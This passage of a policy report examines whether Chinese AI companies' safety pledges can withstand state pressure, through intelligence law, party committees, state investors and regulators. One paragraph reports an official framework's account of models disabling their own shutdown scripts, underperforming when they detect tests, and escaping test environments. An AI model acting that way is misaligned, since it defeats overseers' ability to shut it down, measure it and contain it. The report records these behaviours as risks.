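Huawei argued for the narrow reading when foreign governments began to treat the company as a security risk. It commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which in May 2018 disputed that Chinese law obliged the company to help with spying. Huawei submitted the 37-page opinion to the US Federal Communications Commission, the Financial Times reported, and then had the London firm Clifford Chance review it. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, a news report, the review generally agreed with Zhong Lun. But *Lawfare by proxy*, published by the Czech China-research project Sinopsis, quotes a disclaimer that the review "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's publicity in Poland had nonetheless called the review independent legal advice.

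Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, responded to Zhong Lun's opinion with his own analysis in March 2019. The blog post *Huawei* reproduces his conclusion that he did not find the opinion convincing. His main objection is that the wording of a statute matters little where no court would hold the state to it, so a Huawei executive would have nobody to appeal to even if Zhong Lun were right about every article. Another specialist, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

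Sinopsis also objects to who wrote the opinion. One of the two lawyers was a party member whom the party had honoured as an outstanding lawyer, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. Huawei could therefore hardly have obtained the opposite opinion from a Beijing firm, so the one it got is weak evidence, though its reading of the law may still be right.

Chinese officials have not relied on the narrow reading either. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs quoted in the Financial Times, acknowledged that organisations and citizens had to assist national intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. That assurance may have helped a company that sold network equipment in Europe, but it does much less for an AI developer that keeps its weights, engineers and servers in China, where the National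 Intelligence Law is the local law. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, also defended the law in the Financial Times. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that the danger lay in expecting ordinary citizens to defend the country against unspecified threats, an idea it said had a bloody history.

Besides making a legal argument, Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with countries that banned its equipment. The offer is a close precedent for an AI safety pledge, because the company was promising outsiders that it would not do something its own government might demand. The Cipher Brief points out that Huawei would break Chinese law if it kept such an agreement by refusing a demand from China's intelligence services. That is true on the broad reading of the law, but on the narrow reading it is true only if the demand itself was lawful.

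### Recorded uses

There is no well-documented public case of an agency using the National Intelligence Law to make a technology company hand something over. The Cipher Brief lists several countries' measures against Chinese companies but no instance of compelled cooperation. Sinopsis explains that warnings cite the statute partly because citing it is easier than revealing classified information about actual incidents. Huawei and TikTok have said that the Chinese government never made such a demand of them.

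We can infer little from the lack of cases, because a company that received a demand would have to keep it secret. The public record could look the same whether the agencies used the law every week or had never used it. There is more public evidence about the Counterespionage Law. Carlsson notes that China has detained several foreign professionals since that law took effect, and a detained foreigner usually has an embassy that asks questions. An engineer in Hangzhou who copied a model for a security agency would attract no such attention. Neither sceptics nor the companies can show from this record whether the state often overrides companies.

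### User data, model weights and safety tests

The National Intelligence Law closely fits an intelligence agency's demand for a foreign official's conversations with a Chinese chatbot. The conversations are files that officers can examine and take under Article 16, and they may well contain the kind of information about foreigners that Article 11 describes. Tanner adds that the Cybersecurity Law gives officials far more specific authority over corporate networks than the National Intelligence Law does. Yet handing over the conversations might not break either safety pledge. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from models, and a company could argue that a lawful handover to the state is not a leak under the Chinese commitments.

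Model weights are a harder case because they are a tool and contain no intelligence about anybody. If a company had withheld a model because it was too good at breaking into computer networks, an agency that asked for a copy would have to argue that it needed the model for intelligence work. That argument would not be difficult to make for a model that can break into foreign networks. The duty to return requisitioned property would not protect the company, because weights are files too and the agency would only want a copy. The agency might also need the company's engineers to run the model, and Article 14 covers that kind of help.

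If the law compelled Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI to privately give a security agency a model it had promised to withhold under the Seoul commitments, the transfer would defeat the purpose of that promise, even if the company argued that it had deployed nothing. The agency doesn't need the law to obtain weights that a company publishes openly, because it can download them like anyone else.

If an official wanted a developer to skip its promised tests for biological weapons risks so that its new model came out before a rival's, the law would provide very little basis for the demand. Article 14 covers help with intelligence work, and skipping a test does not help anyone gather intelligence. The official could cite the economic development mentioned in Article 2, but that article states aims and does not grant a power to command. It would be equally hard to call the test obstruction, unless an agency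 was already using the model secretly and the test might reveal that use. Intelligence officers would also seldom care about a launch date. A ministry or an investor might care a great deal, but their power over the company does not come from this law.

### The duty of secrecy

Article 7's secrecy requirement may be the part most damaging to a company's pledge. A company that handed over a withheld model in response to an intelligence demand could not tell users, foreign governments or the other signatories. The Seoul commitments require an account of government involvement, but outsiders could not tell if the company had left the demand out. A complaint under Article 27 would not alert them either, since it goes to the authorities. A Chinese company therefore cannot promise to reveal every intelligence demand without promising to break the law, so its pledge lacks independence of disclosure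 for these demands.

Other laws extend the uncertainty to information unconnected to any particular demand. Carlsson describes a newer category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Because companies cannot predict what an inquiry will turn up, she argues, they may avoid thorough due diligence, the checks on whether a business meets its obligations. They may also become warier of employing foreigners. The same worry could discourage outside safety testing. A foreign laboratory that measured how well a Chinese model attacks computer networks might learn something a security agency considered sensitive, and nobody could be sure beforehand whether it would.

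Tencent and DeepSeek still went ahead with outside assessments, so the secrecy laws have not prevented all such testing. Article 7 also does not cover every form of state pressure. If a ministry official phoned a company to speed up a release, the article's secrecy duty would apply only if the call touched on intelligence work. The company might still keep quiet about the call for fear of annoying the ministry.

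### The American order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July and quotes its account of the risks. DHS calls DeepSeek "privately-owned", so its case does not depend on the state owning a share. It argues that Chinese law gives cyber and intelligence authorities "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure, and that DeepSeek's servers are in China. Prompts from American officials or their contractors could therefore give Beijing useful intelligence.

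The law is at its strongest here because the concern is user data, and the argument holds even if no Chinese agency has ever asked DeepSeek for anything. A cautious government has good reason not to send its employees' prompts to servers that a rival's intelligence services can lawfully search. But the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An American firm that runs the open weights on its own servers need not send anything to China, so the argument about access doesn't apply to it. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) also reports, among DHS's reasons, a concern that the models themselves "may contain malware", and DHS has to rely on that concern for such products. Neither concern is evidence of whether DeepSeek keeps its promise to red-team its models.

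Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions to the order, and private businesses and individuals may keep using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order excludes national security systems, but a separate measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory bans DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

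Beijing replied the day the order was published. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' legitimate rights and interests. In the quoted remarks, she did not dispute that Chinese agencies could gain access to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

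## Party committees and state shareholders in AI companies

The National Intelligence Law gives officials little basis for hurrying a launch or cancelling a safety test, but they may not need a law if the company has an internal party organisation or a government fund among its shareholders. Party organisations are common in Chinese companies of every kind, and government funds have bought shares in several AI developers. It is much harder to establish whether either changes what a company does than to establish that they are present.

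### What the rules require

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires party members to form an organisation in any workplace that has at least three of them. Article 18 of the Company Law, as revised in 2023, repeats the requirement and obliges companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities. Both rules apply regardless of who owns the company.

The formal role of a company's party organisation depends on whether the company is state-owned or private. In a state-owned firm, the party constitution gives the party committee a leading role, in which it discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, the party organisation implements party policy, guides and oversees the company's compliance with the law, and leads the trade union and youth league. These duties give it no formal authority over products or research.

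According to Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), party committees in state firms already handled managers' appointments, promotions and party discipline before the current reforms, and many executives held a party post alongside their corporate one. Party organisations in private firms usually do more modest work, such as holding study sessions on leaders' speeches, recruiting members and arranging volunteer work. The party secretary is often a founder or senior manager, in which case the party organisation and the management are partly the same people.

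The party has since expanded its demands on private companies. In December 2019 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called on them to set up party committees, which Lin and Milhaupt identify as the first such call. In September 2020 the Central Committee's General Office issued an opinion on "united front work" (the party's efforts to win over people outside its ranks) in the private sector. The opinion called for a core group of businesspeople the party could rely on at critical moments. Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official business federation, proposed that party organisations in private firms also have a say in hiring and monitor conduct inside the company. The opinion made it politically riskier to ignore the party but didn't give party organisations a legal veto over company boards.

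### Which companies wrote the party into their charters

A reform of state-owned companies let researchers measure how firms respond to the party's expectations. From 2015, the party required state-owned firms to write its role into their charters, which set out how a company is governed. It did not ask private firms to do so at that stage. If ownership alone determined how much control the party has, all state-owned firms and no private firms would have made the change.

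Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that a Chinese company's ownership is a poor guide to how much the state controls it. In their view, the state controls its own companies less than people assume, because it has too many to supervise and their managers pursue their own interests. It controls private companies more than one would expect from their ownership, because courts protect these companies poorly and they need official favour to grow.

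Lin and Milhaupt searched the 2015 to 2018 disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen for charter amendments on the Party's role. They then checked each amendment by hand against ten model provisions that the state's asset regulator had circulated. By the end of 2018, about 13 percent of the firms owned by the central government and 9 percent of those owned by local governments had not made the required amendments. Among private firms, 143 of 2,438 (5.9 percent) had amended their charters without being asked.

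The private firms mostly chose provisions that cost them little. The table gives the share of adopting companies that included each provision.

| Charter provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
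| The party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| One person is both chairman and party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Only about 2 percent of the private firms in the sample promised that their boards would consult the party committee. According to the party's own figures, 73 percent of China's non-state companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but the gap is wide enough to show that firms often have a party organisation without giving it a formal role in decisions.

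Private firms with political connections were more likely to amend their charters. Lin and Milhaupt counted a firm as connected if its chief executive or a director had held a government or party post of at least division rank. A connection raised the probability of an amendment by nearly three percentage points, about half the average of 5.9 percent, but had only a weak effect on which provisions a firm chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private firms were signalling loyalty without handing over any power.

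These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. Information technology companies were among the least likely to amend their charters: 16.5 percent did so, compared with 30.4 percent of the whole sample. But large private firms chose provisions much like those of state-owned firms, and several signatories of the Chinese industry commitments are very large. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were outside the sample because their shares trade in Hong Kong or New York. The data also end a year before the party first called on private companies to set up committees, so the share of private firms with such provisions may well have grown since.

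### Evidence of influence on decisions

A charter provision shows what a company has agreed to, but not whether a party committee ever changed a decision. Lin and Milhaupt still think it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the charter amendments as rhetoric. Some state firms negotiated with their regulator through several rounds of drafting, which they would be unlikely to do if the wording had no effect.

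In January 2017, shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled company, voted on a charter amendment about the party's role. It failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed. The asset regulator then suspended votes on such amendments at firms where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. When the company tried again that May, the amendment passed almost unanimously. Outside shareholders had delayed the party by four months. The episode shows that both sides took the charter seriously, but because the vote concerned the party's own role, it is little evidence of whether a committee would interfere with an engineering team's test results.

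Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that China has moved beyond ordinary state capitalism, in which the government mainly owns and invests, to "party-state capitalism", which puts the party's political survival first. Their evidence includes party organisations in private firms, state investment in those firms, and political pressure on foreign companies in China. Because they use examples rather than a measured sample, their work explains why the party would want influence better than it shows how often the party uses it. Chen and Lin (2021), in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, likewise treat party-building as an attempt to strengthen control, and examine how Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong reacted.

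In a letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that companies should disclose directors' ranks in the government or party and name anyone who sits on both the board and the internal party committee. Investors could then judge how closely a company is tied to the party-state. The same information would help anyone assessing a safety pledge, although it would not reveal what the committee had discussed.

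### Funds, special shares and customers

State money most often reaches an AI company as an investment from a fund that a city or district government owns. Such a fund has the ordinary rights of a shareholder, and it may also decide whether the company gets more money next year. Lin and Puchniak, in *Institutional Investors in China*, describe the party as the architect of the country's institutional investors and their direct or indirect controller. If they are right, some investors that look commercial may also answer to the party.

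Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state much more influence than an ordinary stake of the same size. A state-backed investor typically buys about 1 percent of an important subsidiary and receives a board seat or a veto over certain matters. Weibo, the social media company, agreed to this in 2020. It told American investors that the state-backed shareholder could appoint one of three directors at a Chinese subsidiary and veto some decisions about content.

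The state is also a customer. A company that sells mainly to government offices and state-owned firms has a reason to keep officials happy, whoever owns its shares.

### Zhipu

Zhipu is the best-documented case, because it had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and they and their allies have agreed to vote together. DIGITIMES put the group's voting rights at about 37 percent in April 2025. According to the prospectus, which saranormous posted in translation, new investment reduced this to 33 percent by the end of that year and to 30.2 percent after the listing.

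The prospectus also lists the investors in each round. Six of the later investors appear from their names to be local government funds or companies. The percentages below are calculated from the registered capital each one received.

| Investor | Round completed | Investment (RMB) | Share of Zhipu in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's AI industry fund | November 2024 | 200 million | 1.2% |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 million | 2.1% |
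| Daxing district industrial fund, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 million | 1.2% |
| Haihe fund, Tianjin | December 2024 | 950 million | 3.9% |
| Zhuhai Huafa Group | May 2025 | 500 million | 2.1% |
| Pudong fund, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 million | 2.1% |

Together they supplied RMB2.95 billion, about 35 percent of what Zhipu raised before listing, but received only about 12 percent of the shares because they bought at a high price. The total government share was larger. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) also names state investors in Hangzhou and Chengdu.

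The cities that hold these shares could not outvote the founders, and they compete with one another for AI companies. Chengdu's high-tech zone invested RMB300 million hoping to create Sichuan's first major AI model, according to a Caixin report reproduced on Global Neighbours. An investor with that aim would want Zhipu to grow quickly and hire locally. It would have little use for a dangerous model that Zhipu had withheld, but it might well object to a safety test that delayed a launch.

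In early 2025 Zhipu would have found such an objection hard to ignore, because it could not have gone on for long without its investors. In the first half of that year it had revenue of RMB191 million, lost RMB2.36 billion and used up about RMB327 million in cash every month. The share sale of July 2026 made it much less dependent on any one investor. But the announcement by Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's formal name, listed 445.8 million existing shares. If the founders' group had neither bought nor sold since the listing, it held slightly under 30 percent of those shares even before the sale, less than the one-third needed to be sure of blocking a charter amendment.

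Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, at least six months before any of the six investments in the table. Before those investments, its largest backers included the delivery company Meituan, an affiliate of the payments company Ant Group, and venture capital firms. This is modest evidence that state shareholders did not prompt the pledge, though some of the venture funds may have had state money. Zhipu's ownership has also changed since it made the commitments it is now responsible for keeping.

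The state's role as a customer is harder to measure. Zhipu sells to private companies and public bodies, and in the first half of 2025 its five largest customers provided 40 percent of its revenue. The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* reports that local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned enterprises. The same governments may therefore influence both its capital and its sales. Jiang's *Zhipu, one of China's 'AI Tigers', raises US$210 million* reports that state-backed investors also joined Zhipu in financing a RMB1.5 billion venture fund, which Zhipu set up to back smaller start-ups.

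About 85 percent of Zhipu's revenue in that half-year came from models installed on customers' own computers. Zhipu has less control over how customers use these models than it would if the models ran on its own servers, and it might never find out if a state customer misused one.

Zhipu's prospectus lists among its main risks that new AI regulation in China could impose obligations that harm the business. It also discloses that the US government put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. Zhipu almost certainly has that many, since it had 657 people in research and development alone by June 2025. In June 2026 Zhipu, whose formal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed to sell shares in Shanghai as well, which would make it subject to the governance code for listed companies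 there. According to Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders, the 2018 version of this code also requires listed companies to establish party organisations. Only state-controlled companies must also write party-building into their charters, and Zhipu is not state-controlled.

### DeepSeek and ByteDance

DeepSeek started out with much less state money than Zhipu. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it had no government shareholder when it signed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. But in March 2025, soon after its R1 model had made it famous, The Information reported that some employees had to hand in their passports and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. If that report is right, the state gained a good deal of control over DeepSeek before it owned any of it. Graylin and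 colleagues report that the state has since become a part-owner, but this would then be weaker evidence of a change in control than it might seem.

ByteDance is a private company with investors from around the world. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, Reuters reported that August. One of the three was a fund backed by China's internet regulator. The purchase came with a board seat, which went to an official named Wu Shugang. TikTok has said the stake does not affect ByteDance's business outside China.

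This seat gives the state more insight into decisions than any local fund has at Zhipu, but it is on the board of the subsidiary that holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news services. ByteDance signed the industry commitments through another subsidiary, its cloud business Volcano Engine. A director concerned with what Chinese users see might have no formal say over whether Volcano Engine tests a model for dangerous capabilities, but could still ask about the testing, and ByteDance's managers would have good reason to answer.

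### Could a party committee overrule a safety decision?

At a private company, the party committee has no formal power to reverse a decision by managers to withhold a model. Suppose Zhipu's engineers found that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and its managers decided to withhold it, as the company had promised in Seoul. If the party secretary disagreed, company law would not require the managers to give way. Even if the company's charter made the board consult the party committee, the directors would only have to hear the objection before they voted.

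The party could instead pressure Zhipu's directors and managers individually. Its constitution obliges members to carry out party decisions, so a district or city party committee could instruct those who are members. Anyone who refused would risk party discipline and probably their career. This could work, but only if someone in the party outside the company already wanted the model released, and that person could usually get a ministry to call the company directly.

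The main reply to the claim that party committees threaten safety pledges is that Beijing seldom needs a committee of employees, because it can refuse a licence, open an investigation or stop a company's funding. ByteDance's experience supports this argument. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and videos, because of vulgar content. ByteDance closed it, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen the party's work inside the company. The regulator had forced the closure, and the party's larger role came afterwards as a way of making amends.

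The reply is convincing about party committees, but it does little to show that the safety pledges are independent of the state. A company that could safely ignore its party secretary might still have to obey its regulator. The committee may also make the state's stronger tools, such as regulation, more useful by alerting officials to a withheld model. A party secretary who is also a senior manager would know about the model, and reports to a higher party body as part of the job. An instruction sent back through the secretary would be unlikely to appear in any company filing.

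No public case shows a party committee reversing a safety decision at a Chinese AI company but, as with the intelligence law, the absence of cases proves little. The claim that safety commitments are not independent of state direction is strongest for the state-owned signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI arm, where the party committee is supposed to lead and can settle major questions before the board votes. However, neither signed the Seoul commitments.

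## What Chinese regulators order and what Beijing wants

Most orders to Chinese AI developers come from ministries and regulators, and most are public. They show what the state already requires companies to do in the name of safety. Together with the leadership's statements, they are also the best evidence for judging the sceptics' second premise, that Beijing would want companies to break their safety pledges in the cases that matter.

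### Rules for public models

The main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other government bodies. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Regulators often test the model before accepting the filing.

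The assessment is mostly about content. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. A technical standard specifies how to test for compliance. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks in five categories, including political content, discrimination and the infringement of people's rights. Testers draw a sample, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with some marks users can see and others hidden in the file's metadata.

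*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) identifies control of information as a central aim of the chatbot rules and their predecessors. The Seoul commitments instead concern what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon. A model could pass the content test, which checks what a chatbot tells the public, and still be able to break into a bank's network. The measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

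A newer state project has much the same emphasis. In July 2026 an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None directly measures whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the existing standard.

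The rules still affect companies' safety pledges, because the CAC has a say in every major launch and even its informal requests are therefore hard to refuse. No public case shows the CAC using this power to make a company skip a safety test. Its involvement usually slows releases, but because of concerns about political content rather than severe risks.

### Keeping technology and staff in China

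In 2026 officials became more concerned with which foreigners could obtain Chinese AI. In April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, ordered Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The Straits Times reported investigations into whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June the authorities issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The newspaper also reported that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms, so the passport restrictions reported at DeepSeek in 2025 may have been an early case of a wider policy.

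The Manus order is strong evidence of state power. If the Chinese government can order an American company to give up a start-up that has already left China, a developer based in Beijing or Hangzhou can hardly expect to refuse its orders. But the Manus order concerned who owned the technology, and nobody had to break a safety promise to obey it.

In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. NDRC officials also attended. People familiar with the talks said that participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones, and that officials brought up new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups. It was unclear whether any of these measures would take effect.

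One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. Such a law could matter more for safety pledges than the export limits. Depending on how broadly it defined a leak, an engineer might face a national security charge for telling a journalist that a company had secretly given a dangerous model to a state agency.

Mythos, an Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Chinese officials feared that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security firm 360, had publicly said that China needed a Mythos of its own. 360 sells to the government and signed the Chinese industry commitments, so at least one signatory's founder wants China to have the kind of model that severe-risk pledges are supposed to restrain. Other Chinese companies were also trying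 to develop their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Loss of control in the official framework

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. State research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

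The two earlier versions had already mentioned loss of control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. Both described it as something that might happen one day. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

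TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour the industry has reported. Some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others performed below their ability when they detected a test, or escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems outside it. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. The framework also points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that its developer can't fix every copy.

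Participants at the Seoul summit were concerned about much the same dangers. The framework is therefore evidence against the suspicion that Chinese officials mean little more than political security by "AI safety."

But the framework doesn't oblige companies to do anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of later standards and rules. The third version calls for equal weight on development and safety, but the same sentence makes innovation and development the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it recommends only research into common guidelines. A company that released a model above its own risk threshold would face no penalty under the framework.

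The CAC has been somewhat more specific about agents. In May, it and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

### The October export proposal

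On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

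According to Xinhua's report on the proposal (2026), a company would be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a foreign customer's computers, but not if foreigners used it through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which software sends requests to the developer's servers). A company that releases AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

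A foreign safety lab could examine a Chinese model through an API, but the developer might need a licence to send the lab the weights. Models that are very good at hacking are the most likely to contain restricted technology, so the licensing rules could make them the hardest to examine closely.

The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology might go further than anything in the Chinese industry commitments. No licence could permit the export of banned technology, so a company presumably could not publish the weights of a model that fell under the ban. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits. If it did, the state would force companies to withhold a kind of model that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI may already have to withhold under the Seoul commitments.

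However, an export ban does not stop Chinese agencies from using a model. The ministry justified the controls by citing the harm that could follow if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such technology, and China's security services presumably would not put themselves in either category.

Companies had some influence over the proposal. The commerce ministry said in published answers to reporters (2026) that it had listened to major companies before drafting the list. The proposal was milder than the July reports had suggested, since it did not restrict foreign access through APIs and made open release easy. Concordia AI described the controls in a briefing headline as "not the end of open weight". The companies may have talked the ministry out of stricter limits, or the ministry may never have intended to impose them.

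### Plans for an AI law

China has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Chinese experts have written their own drafts. So far the legislature has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. It put an article on AI into the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the article added no new binding duties.

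The proposal closest to the Seoul promise came from a roundtable of legal experts in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly or could be used only inside China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also considers a tiered system possible. If one became law, a Chinese company could no longer release a highly dangerous model by setting itself a lenient threshold.

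| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment, algorithm filing and content rules for public services | August 2023 | In force |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | In force |
| Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | April 2026 | Issued |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Issued |
| Rules on overseas deals | June 2026 | Issued |
| Travel curbs on AI staff at private firms | Reported in the press | Reported as expanded |
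| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Published, not binding |
| Registration before exporting listed technologies | 16 October 2026 | In force until the final catalogue replaces it |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | 16 October 2026 | Proposal, open for comment until 15 November |
| General AI law | No date | Under research |

None of the measures in force requires a developer to set a threshold for severe risk or to withhold a model that crosses one.

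### Divided authority in Beijing

Several institutions issued these measures, and they do not all want the same things from AI companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes authority over frontier AI as fragmented among the CAC, the NDRC, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, and the military. When China adopted its national AI plan in 2017, the science ministry led and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025). The CAC gained influence as chatbots made content a concern in AI regulation.

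This division affects how far a pledge can be relied on. The state security ministry had no visible part in the Chinese industry commitments, and it is the body most likely to want a model that can break into foreign networks. It could ask a company for private access without consulting the officials who organised the pledge, who might never learn of it. But a company might also be able to resist a reckless request from one ministry by pointing to another's guidelines. For example, a manager pressed to rush out an unreliable agent could cite the CAC's rules on blocking improper behaviour.

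The evidence that the ministries have different jobs is much stronger than the evidence that they quarrel over safety. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, notes that the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation to AI talks with the United States in 2024, and that the delegation included officials responsible for science, planning, the internet and industry. This suggests the ministries can coordinate when they have to. On the Sinica Podcast, an analyst described the state as weighing whether Chinese models are competitive, what they mean for cybersecurity and whether they can be controlled. The leadership itself may be undecided. In May 2026 a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

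### Human control and political security

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control". His words give officials a reason to take the subject seriously, and Framework 3.0 repeats the phrase. But the commerce ministry also used it to justify the export controls, so ministries can evidently attach it to quite different policies. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control.

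An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports that reading. It appeared on 13 September, the day before Framework 3.0, in a magazine that the CAC runs. Chen warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). A summary by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, gives the most detail on "hostile forces" that might spread political rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts. *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's post on the ministry's warnings, describes a similar fear that cheap, convincing, machine-written opinion could undermine the party's rule.

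Chen also wrote about hacking, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He worries that foreigners will use AI against China, and little in his comments suggests that he wants Chinese companies to develop dangerous models recklessly. A minister with this concern about foreigners would probably support a company that kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals and foreign governments, but might well want access to it himself.

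A rogue AI, by contrast, would be as dangerous to the party as to anyone else. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the 2025 framework was intended to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, as China Daily reported in November 2025. But officials may not consider the danger urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered a loss of control unlikely to happen soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

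### The drive for adoption

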